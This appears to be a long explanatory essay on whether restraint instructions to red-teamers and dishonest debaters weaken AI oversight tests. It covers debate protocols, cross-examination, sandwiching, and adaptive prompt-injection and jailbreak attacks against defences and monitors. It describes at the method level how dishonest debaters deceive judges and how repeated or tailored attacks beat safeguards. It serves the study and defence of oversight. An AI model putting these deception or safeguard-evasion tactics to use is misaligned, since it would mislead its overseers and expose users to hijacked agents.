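# What adversarial tests show when the evaluators are told to hold back

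## What it means to tell an adversarial evaluator to hold back

In adversarial testing, someone tries to make a safeguard fail so that its owners can find the weaknesses before a real opponent does. In AI safety, the testers include red-teamers, who attack an AI system or its defences, and people who play a deceptive AI in experiments. Organisers often ask testers not to use certain tactics, including some that would work.

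In debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, two people argued for opposing answers to a physics problem, and a judge who did not know the answer had to pick the right one. In one version, a debater could ask what the opponent had meant by something earlier in the debate. If the reply came as a surprise, the two went back to that earlier round, settled the meaning and replayed the debate from there. A debater who was about to lose could keep declaring surprise, and the debate would never reach a verdict. The rules did not penalise this, and the organisers relied on the debaters to play in good faith.

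Endless replay is a loophole, a way to win the test (or avoid losing it) that the rules allow but that goes against their purpose. A restraint instruction is a request not to use a loophole, and the permitted set is the strategies that remain for someone who obeys it. But the debaters were standing in for AI systems, and we can't rely on an AI system to obey such a request.

### Why people play the part of the machine

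The tests concern protocols, which are the sets of rules, roles and checks that an overseer uses to get answers from, or limit, a system it cannot fully trust. This is hardest when the system knows more than its overseer. If the overseer cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, rewarding answers that look good trains the system to sound true. Researchers call the search for better methods "scalable oversight".

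One candidate is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game. Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

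Counting primes shows how that could be so. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the number of primes below some enormous number, along with a total for the lower half of the range. At least one half must then contain an error, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob points again, and so on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that, but could never have done the full count. In the complexity-theory version given by Irving and colleagues, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) checks can settle problems in the class NP when given a single proposed answer, and everything in PSPACE, which most theorists believe to be far larger, when watching a debate.

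That theorem assumes that both sides play optimally. As the paper accepts, when the judges are human and the questions are messy, the claim about lying has to be tested by running debates and seeing who wins.

In 2019 AI systems could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people as the debaters. AI systems can now debate, but for a while there was still a reason to use people, because they were better liars. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), when a single adviser argued for a wrong answer, human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the suspected cause is still relevant. Training for helpfulness and honesty may have left it bad at deceiving on request. When a test uses such a model as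 its liar, the liar is held back even if the instructions don't ask for it.

### How non-experts test an unreliable expert

Experimenters must know the right answer in advance to score a judge, so they assign the sides, which the original game let the agents choose. An honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends the worse one. The dishonest debater is an adversarial evaluator, a person or AI system whose job is to make the protocol fail so that others can measure its weaknesses.

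The usual design is called "sandwiching", after a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It places a capable but unreliable source of help between non-experts who cannot do the task alone and experts who can. The non-experts use the protocol to get good answers from the unreliable source, and the experts only grade the result at the end. If the non-experts get close to expert accuracy, that is some evidence that the same protocol might let experts supervise a system beyond their own level.

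In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in which people chatted with an AI assistant and there was no debate. In one of the two tasks, people had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of about 5,000 words. They got 49% right alone and 77% with the assistant, which got 67% at best by itself. Readers with unlimited time got roughly 94%. The assistant made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead people.

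Michael and colleagues added the adversary. Debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued over hard questions about science fiction stories. They could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest accuracy achievable in practice was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were doubtful.

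A few months later, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters on questions from the same collection in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design outside debate, to people who describe the software they want in plain language and cannot check the resulting code.

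All these figures depend on how good the dishonest side was. Irving and Askell said the question for such experiments is whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Debaters picked at random might lose with lies that practised debaters would learn to win with. Michael and colleagues conceded that, in their own experiment, there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters failed to find or gave up on too easily.

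### Five kinds of limit

Nobody told the dishonest debaters in the New York study to hold back, but they still fell short of the best possible liar, for reasons quite different from those in the replay case. Reports of adversarial tests tend to conflate several kinds of limit, and at least five should be distinguished.

- A banned method. The organisers name a technique and forbid it, although the evaluator could use it. The prompt that Michael and colleagues gave to GPT-4 as a debater forbade it to write lines for the judge or the opponent, on pain of disqualification.

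- A restricted target. Some part of the system is out of bounds, whatever the method. A red-teamer might have permission to attack a company's chatbot but not its servers or its staff.

- A good-faith rule. The rule works only if players keep to its purpose, because nothing in the game penalises abuse. The replay rule is one. It bans no particular move, since asking for a replay is sometimes exactly what a debater should do.

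- A limit enforced by software. In the New York debates each turn ran to at most 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, and the platform certified that each quotation was verbatim. It also held back both speeches until both were ready, because liars tended to take longer and the judge might have noticed.

- Limited skill, time or access. The evaluator would use a better attack but does not know of one, runs out of hours, or cannot see the part of the system where it lies.

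Banned methods, restricted targets and good-faith rules all rely on the evaluator's self-restraint, unlike a character cap or a lack of talent. The distinction matters because a character cap can be part of the finished protocol, where it would also apply to an AI debater, whereas a request restrains only someone willing to comply.

The same restriction can be enforced in one test and requested in another, and a single test can use both approaches. Human debaters in the New York study could not pass off an invented quotation as certified, because the software checked, while GPT-4 was told in its prompt to copy the text exactly. Bowman and colleagues asked their participants not to read the whole story from start to finish, but also enforced a five-minute limit with a timer that submitted whatever answer stood when it ran out. (Their participants were the overseers, so these restrictions applied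 to the overseer rather than the adversary.) The researchers also dropped one participant from each of their two groups for being too good. One of these, apparently a gifted speed-reader, got 89% on the story questions with no help. Had this person stayed in, the "non-expert" group would have included someone who hardly needed the assistant.

It is hard to establish how common explicit requests to hold back are. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and finds thirteen ways their instructions vary. Several match the list above: forbidden actions, the target, mandatory formats, the expertise of the participants, and resource limits, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Good-faith rules are not a separate category. Instructions for human red-teamers frequently say what not to do, while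 instructions for AI attackers often assert that no ethical constraint applies, so two exercises against the same system can differ in restraint simply because one used people. Some of the published reports omit the instructions, so readers can only infer what the evaluators left untried and why.

### Why organisers ask for restraint

The most obvious reason to tell an evaluator to hold back is to avoid harm. A successful attack can hurt the person it targets or the people who use a live service. Laws and ethics requirements also rule out some of these attacks. For example, a dishonest debater could in principle find out who the judge is and offer a bribe, but no university would approve an experiment that allowed it. Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities from one another until each debate was over, so they didn't need to ask debaters not to bribe the judge.

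Another reason to ask evaluators to hold back is to save effort. If the organisers already know that a certain trick beats the judge, they learn very little from twenty more debates won by it, and debates take a lot of work. The New York team collected 413 debates and consultancies, and took almost a year to get from the first pilots to the final results.

Another reason to hold back is to keep the experiment playable, since a debate that never ends yields no data. Sometimes the judge has to hold back, rather than the dishonest side. Irving and Askell described a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. The judge can spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can list what they see, while a human liar struggles to invent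 details that quickly. An AI might have no such trouble, so a win for honesty on those terms would not carry over to AI debaters.

Some researchers want to give debaters an incentive to act in good faith. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) suggests that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who clearly follow agreed rules, with the opponent helping to enforce them. Debaters who broke a rule would then lose the judge's vote, so compliance would no longer depend on goodwill, provided that the judge could recognise a breach.

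Harm, law and cost are good reasons to exclude a move, but they have no bearing on whether a real adversary would use it. Organisers rule out bribery because it is wrong to bribe a judge in an experiment, regardless of whether the bribe would work.

### The question

The opponent that matters most is a fully optimizing adversary, one that picks the most effective strategy available and isn't limited by bans, scruples or fatigue. If restrained evaluators can lead the judge to a wrong answer, so can this adversary, since it can do anything they did. If they try hard and the judge still keeps finding the right answer, the result is harder to interpret. The ban may have removed the moves that would have won (the restriction gap), the evaluators may not have found the best of the moves they had left (the search gap), or the protocol may be sound.

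Defenders of restraint hold that a well-chosen ban removes distractions, so that the test focuses on the mechanism the protocol relies on. Critics answer that a determined attacker will go straight for whatever the ban excluded, so an evaluator's failure to break the protocol under restraint predicts little. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own computer systems, routinely work under restrictions, and their practice suggests a narrower claim, that a result holds only for the targets and methods the tester was allowed. Sports governing bodies, which have long dealt with players who exploit the rules, change the rules or the penalties until players no longer gain from the loophole, rather than relying on requests for restraint.

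## The case for restraint: it isolates the mechanism being tested

When people stand in for AI systems, some features of the experiment belong to the protocol and would remain if AI systems took over the roles, while others exist only because the players are human. A dishonest debater can win by exploiting either kind. But if the win depends on a feature of the human version alone, the organisers learn only that their experiment had a fault, and they have used up a debate that might have tested the protocol.

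Suppose a company tests a new lock by mounting it on a plywood door in a workshop. If its customers have steel doors, the company can sensibly ask the tester not to kick through the plywood, since a burglar won't have that option. Similarly, even a fully optimizing adversary can't exploit a fault that exists only in the experiment, so asking human evaluators to leave it alone shouldn't make the test less realistic. The argument fails if the fault also exists outside the experiment.

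### The OpenAI debates

The replay rule came from a team at OpenAI that ran human debates in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work in a 2020 account. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument would settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

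At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The plan was to show the transcripts to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk and compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything, or after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, but the more serious problem was that the debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

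The team gave up on statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so the researchers wanted an advantage that was obvious to everyone taking part rather than a narrow win over a baseline.

They then ran some debates. Each time the dishonest side won, they tried to state exactly what had gone wrong, wrote a rule to prevent it, made the rule practical for human players and ran more debates. If a set of rules held up, they planned to try harder to break it, with more debates, harder questions, outside red-teamers or a bounty. They hoped to end up with either rules that survived every dishonest strategy they could think of or a strategy that reliably beat debate.

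Restraint makes most sense as part of a loop like this. A dishonest win is useful if it suggests a better rule for AI debaters. When a debater avoids losing by replaying forever, testers learn only how to improve the rules for people.

The early dishonest wins were useful in this sense. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked their own question to gain control of the discussion. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down misleadingly, then made claims that were individually true.

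The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both sides argue at the same time, making two to four claims within 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until none is left or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The team told the judge to assume that one debater was honest. The judge decides the last and narrowest dispute, and the winner of that dispute wins the whole debate.

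### Cross-examination

The rounds made it harder to change the subject, but they also showed how much a debater could gain from ambiguity. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

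"The iceberg" here can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the water spills over only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings, claiming to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater denied that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air if the honest debater denied that the water would spill. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this didn't work reliably with so few characters.

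The team's remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters it would work like this:

1. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can put a question of up to 200 characters to the copy. For example, does "the iceberg's displacement" refer to the ice and the air, or only to the ice?
3. The copy answers without knowing what has happened in the debate since, so it can't tell which meaning would be more convenient.
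4. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and quote an answer to the judge.

If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, because spilling depends on the total. If it usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes rather than sinking. If the answers conflict, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A copy might also refuse to answer clearly, and the team hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and quote the evasion.

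In the complexity-theory version of debate, cross-examination also extends the range of problems the judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Theorists believe NEXP is larger, and even checking a proposed solution to a NEXP problem can take exponential time. In an April 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with.

### Why the human version needed good faith

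People can't be saved and copied, so the human debaters used the replay rule instead. When a debate ended without a further replay, each debater must have been able to predict the other's answers to every question they wanted to use. This has the same effect as making both sides commit to their answers in advance, which is the purpose of cross-examination.

Debaters had to avoid endless replays and to talk to each other openly enough that surprises became rare. Both expectations were explicit but applied only to this procedure, and the published rules did not ban any debating tactic by name.

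Barnes and colleagues accepted that they couldn't assume good faith in general. They thought the assumption was acceptable here because they believed they already had a mechanism that would give AI systems the right incentive, and only needed a version that people could play.

They also sketched a version for teams of two, which would replace some of the good faith with an incentive. Say Alice debates Bob while their partners wait outside. Alice and Bob can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob's answer to a question depends on what has happened since he made the original claim, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the point that the question was about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far, sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If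 the guess is right, Alice's team wins. A debater who keeps changing his meaning should be easier to catch, because his answers will look suspiciously convenient.

The researchers had not tested this version, and readers of the write-up soon found problems. One pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team that expects the judge to rule against it should challenge immediately, whether or not Bob has done anything wrong. Another suggested that Alice should win outright if Bob and his partner gave different answers to a yes-or-no question. But then Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might disagree, and Bob and his partner could protect themselves by always answering yes.

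The exchange is a good argument for simply asking people to behave. The proposed incentive would have closed one loophole and opened several more, and the organisers could have spent months on these without learning much about AI debaters. The coin-toss problem, for instance, can't arise with AI debaters, because real copies are available and nobody has to guess. The obscure question is less clearly harmless, because an AI debater might also ask its opponent's copies one ten times and show the judge the one answer that differs.

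### Giving the adversary an advantage elsewhere

Organisers who ask for restraint in one part of a test can give the adversary an advantage in another. Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled how to choose which challenged objection the next round should cover, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. That debater could then steer the debate away from its weakest claims, so an honest win under this rule would probably also happen under a fairer one.

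*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, August 2020) invited outsiders to play the dishonest role. Barnes wanted people who understood the physics, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. She asked them to be adversarial in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the experiment, which presumably meant reporting a fault in the set-up rather than exploiting it to win.

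Barnes planned to start with a few collaborators, and expected them to find holes that had nothing to do with debate itself. If the team could fix those holes and the debate mechanism still seemed sound, they would probably bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The restraint was therefore meant to be temporary. Offering prizes from the start might have produced little more than a list of bugs in the web interface, which Barnes called "slightly janky".

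The pilot favoured the honest side in one respect. The team offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more, but at first offered no pay for the dishonest role. A win for the honest side might therefore have reflected practice as much as the merits of debate.

Even with good faith about replays, the debates exposed a serious weakness in the mechanism. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported in December 2020 that dishonest debaters could often build long arguments whose flaws neither side could locate, and that the team had no fix.

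### Experiments that asked for less

The New York debates run by Michael and colleagues relied much less on restraint. The researchers asked debaters to get the highest average score they could, and ranked honest and dishonest performances on separate leaderboards. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. If the judge ended at 80%, the debater lost about 0.3 points, and at 10% they lost about 3.3. The researchers didn't penalize debaters for long debates, because they didn't want to give someone who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

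Stalling came up in this project too. In some of the pilots, debates ran until both debaters agreed to stop, and one could bait the other into arguing the same points repeatedly. Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate instead of relying on the debaters' good faith, and penalized the judge 0.05 points for each extra round.

Their account of the pilots, their feedback forms and their notes from feedback sessions contain no ban on any strategy for human debaters. The notes even include advice on lying. If the judge asks for evidence for the other side, a dishonest consultant can claim the story contains none.

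The ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy in that study therefore doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to hold back. But the researchers didn't need to ask for restraint because people can play every part of their protocol. Nobody had to imitate a saved copy, so the results can't show whether cross-examination works. Using people to test a mechanism that people can't carry out will require a substitute for it, and probably some good faith.

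Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments on a related method called factored evaluation. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) describes a game in which an honest expert and a malicious one give a judge competing answers to a question about a music review. The judge can read at most 650 characters and ask up to six further questions. Each question goes to a new judge, who faces the same choice between two experts, so the game grows into a tree. The only limit on deception that Ought listed was that nobody could lie about quotations or their position in the text.

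The trees became too big to finish. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path and to yield to each other's answers everywhere else. This was an explicit agreement to hold back, but it also applied to the honest expert, and its purpose was to save time. It arguably made the game more like debate, which also follows only one path through an argument.

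A later experiment produced the kind of dishonest win that defenders of restraint consider uninformative. Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews and support them with evidence, while a second expert could respond only with short quotations from the review. The published method did not ban deceptive strategies. Different judges assessed different steps of each argument, and at one pass mark they accepted 9 of the 25 false claims. In eight of those nine cases, the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing.

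One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the spread of the film's artistic take on history. The evidence offered for the claim did not establish it, but the second expert could not show this with a quotation. Ought proposed allowing explanations in future rebuttals. More wins of this kind would have confirmed that the format was too restrictive, but shown little about whether factored evaluation works.

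### Whether AI debaters would have the missing incentive

The OpenAI team relied on good faith from human debaters, reasoning that AI debaters wouldn't need it. This seems right for endless replays, which human debaters had to forgo but which aren't possible in the AI version. A saved copy can answer without interrupting the main debate, so nobody has to replay anything, and the depth limit caps the number of rounds.

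Cross-examination is less certain to work. The honest debater has to know which answer the opponent's copies will give to attack the right claim. Barnes and colleagues assumed that two copies of the same model would each know everything the other knew. A reader objected that each copy might sensibly spend its effort on its own side of the argument. Someone racing a copy of themselves to solve different puzzles would concentrate on their own, and wouldn't know what the copy had worked out about the other. A respondent suggested running both debaters on one model so that they shared its internal activity, but was fairly uncertain about such details.

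The team also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would want to stick to. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict it. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't confer in secret. If teammates can settle on a move by reasoning alone, their opponents can work out that move and beat it. The winning reply is just as predictable, so no choice is stable. Training AI systems on a game like this might produce strange or erratic behaviour, and then the team could not rely on the incentive that was supposed to replace good faith.

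Stalling was also a concern in designing rules for AI debaters. Barnes and Christiano considered choosing at random which side would pick the subject of the next round. A dishonest debater could then ask the same question whenever it had control, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because debates that always ended in draws would be unusable.

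This time the team relied on incentives rather than good faith. Debaters would have to give up a small part of their score each time they chose the subject. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can choose the subject several times, expose the flaw, and more than recover the lost points by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no flaw to find, so it loses a little more each time it chooses. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends.

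The team had good reason to ask people not to abuse the replay rule, since AI debaters would have no such rule to abuse. A broader request not to stall would have been a mistake, because until the team introduced payments, it could have hidden a fault that AI debaters shared.

Barnes did not think human experiments could provide strong assurance about powerful AI systems. She told Filan she hoped for something better than "humans tried to break it and they couldn't", such as principled arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies. The payment rule has such an argument. Cross-examination had one too, but that argument assumed the debaters could predict each other's answers. Tests with human debaters playing in good faith could not show whether AI systems would do so.

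## The case against: a restrained test does not predict a determined attacker

Computer security specialists would make a more general objection to restraint, that a defence is only as good as its weakest point because the attacker chooses where to attack. Organisers often ban a tactic because they know it works, and a real attacker would probably try it first for the same reason.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, quotes a popular textbook's version of this rule, the "Principle of Easiest Penetration", under which defenders must expect an intruder to use any available means. Defenders should also expect the intruder to know how the system works. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. Cryptographers now take this to mean that only the key should need to stay secret, as Petitcolas (2023)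 explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out eventually.

An adversary who knows a protocol's rules can find the loopholes that its designers know about. Suppose one trick fools the judge in 90% of debates and the next best trick fools the judge in 20%. If the organisers ban the first trick and the evaluators obey, the protocol seems to fail in only 20% of debates, but a determined attacker would use the banned trick and beat it in 90%.

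Some security researchers think people apply the weakest-point rule too widely. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft report, asks why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year when so many attacks are possible. Someone who knows your dog's name may occasionally get into your bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts the aim of stopping every attack in high-assurance settings, but not for financial crime aimed at two billion people.

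Overseeing a powerful AI system is closer to the high-assurance case. The system might need to fool only one overseer, not a million victims, and a trick that worked once could work for every copy of the system.

### Fixed attacks make defences look too strong

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to defend AI systems against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Developers often test their defences against a fixed list of old attacks. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or revises to beat the specific defence, usually works much better.

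Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, mainly using automated methods that repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and try to improve on it. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist prompt injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attacks' success rate was somewhat lower, at 71%, against a filter called PIGuard.

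They also ran an online competition with cash prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favors people, because many of them could try each scenario, while the search got a single run of up to 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

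Results for the MELON defence support Kerckhoffs's advice. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it still takes the same actions, which works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second request. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% with full information about how it worked.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar jump. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes attacks that its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks the testers had not used to develop them, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

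The gap isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that gets few tries and learns only whether its attacks succeed. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker succeeded 28% of the time. It made no progress against Progent, which restricts the actions an agent can take instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

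Other defences that control an agent's actions may also hold up. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded in four of 61 cases (6.56%) with one model and six of 61 (9.84%) with another. Raising the limit from 200 to 500 queries per case didn't help the attacker with the model that was retested. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that every defence fails under a determined attack.

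Still, developers have difficulty attacking their own work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that nobody has put these newer defences through a standard, independent adaptive test. The precedent in image recognition is discouraging. Ma and colleagues recount that researchers in 2018 broke many defences that had done well against fixed attacks, and that another team in 2020 broke thirteen more, all of which had already gone through some form of adaptive testing.

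### Many attempts at the same task

A determined attacker can also keep trying. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to give some instructions priority over others. For example, if a service's operator tells the model never to reveal a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it. To test the training, they had 127 remote workers in the United States attack the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers for violations.

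The workers could refine their attacks as they went. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. The successful workers on each combination shared a bounty of $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually $510 in total. The only worker to beat a combination would get the whole amount, so workers had a reason to persist with hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

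| System | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task | Success per task predicted by the simple formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% | 39% |
| Trained model | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 19% |
| Trained model with monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 8% |

The per-attempt rates make even the original model look fairly safe, but the workers beat it in more than a third of tasks. The simple formula shows how this happens. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *K* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

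1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

For the original model, each attempt had a 98.5% chance of failing. The chance of failing 33 times in a row is 0.985^33, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The workers actually succeeded in 36.2% of tasks.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues use the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) to show that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They warn that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty. For the trained model in the OpenAI exercise, the formula predicts 19%, but the actual figure was 11.7%, and rounding in the published rates can't explain the difference.

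Differences in difficulty between tasks probably explain much of the gap. If attackers had a 3% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 1.5%. After 33 attempts, they would have beaten about 63% of the first half, or 32% of all tasks instead of 39%. Uneven persistence has a similar effect, because stopping after five attempts lowers one worker's chance of success by more than going on to sixty raises another's.

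The formula fails more badly on CAISI's results. Its testers tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. When they repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to only 80%. If every attempt had been independent and had the same 57% chance of success, the probability of failing 25 times in a row would have been less than one in a billion. Some of the attacks must have had little or no chance of working, even with many repeats.

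*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each harmful request its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). If the attacker draws a new request for each attempt, only the average rate matters and the simple formula still works. If the attacker keeps trying the same request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts instead of exponentially.

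Learning, by contrast, could make a forecast based on early attempts too low, because a worker who comes close on the tenth attempt may do better on the eleventh. But *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants as a group showed little sign of improvement. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the total number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and every model failed at least once.

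An average over all attempts also mixes good attackers with bad ones. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced their results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded in roughly 3% of them. When the organisers ran a subset of the attacks, success approached 100% within ten queries for most models. A real adversary would use the best attacks available.

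The same applies to the success rates per task in the OpenAI exercise. The totals suggest that a "task" was one worker's attempt at one combination, and most combinations had 17 workers. If each worker had an independent 7.1% chance of success against the monitored model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 71%. The true figure is probably lower, since some combinations will have been hard for everyone, but it is presumably well above 7.1%.

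Attackers can even succeed without skill, by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2, with no jailbreak. Under their stricter evaluator, no request succeeded when the model answered each one once, but half succeeded at least once when it answered each one 100 times. But more attempts also mean more chances for a grading error. A cruder check, which only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, counted all 50 requests as successes, although some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

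Which rate matters depends on what happens when an attack fails. If an overseer would notice the first failed attack and shut the system down, the success rate per attempt is the better guide. The OpenAI workers lost only time when they failed. An AI debater in training might play thousands of debates, and a strategy that won a few of them would earn a reward and become more common. Guo and colleagues tried something like this by training an AI attacker against a fixed copy of their model. Its success rate started low and gradually rose, though more slowly with the monitor in place.

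Weak tests can also lead developers to undervalue a safeguard. In tests with fixed attacks, the monitor had seemed to offer the trained model little benefit. But human attackers succeeded in about 31 of 265 tasks without the monitor and 19 of 268 with it, although some of that difference may be chance.

### Trying harder and ignoring a ban

None of these experiments measured how much a test misses when evaluators are banned from using an attack. They varied how hard attackers tried, how many attempts they made and how closely they tailored their attacks to the defence. For example, nobody told half of the OpenAI workers to leave their best attack unused and compared their results with those of the other half.

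The jump from 1% to over 95% in the work of Nasr and colleagues is therefore better evidence of the effect of an incomplete search than of the effect of restrictions. The original evaluators were free to use stronger attacks, but either didn't find them or didn't look. A ban could have a much larger effect than this, or almost none if attackers have a dozen equally good methods and only one is forbidden.

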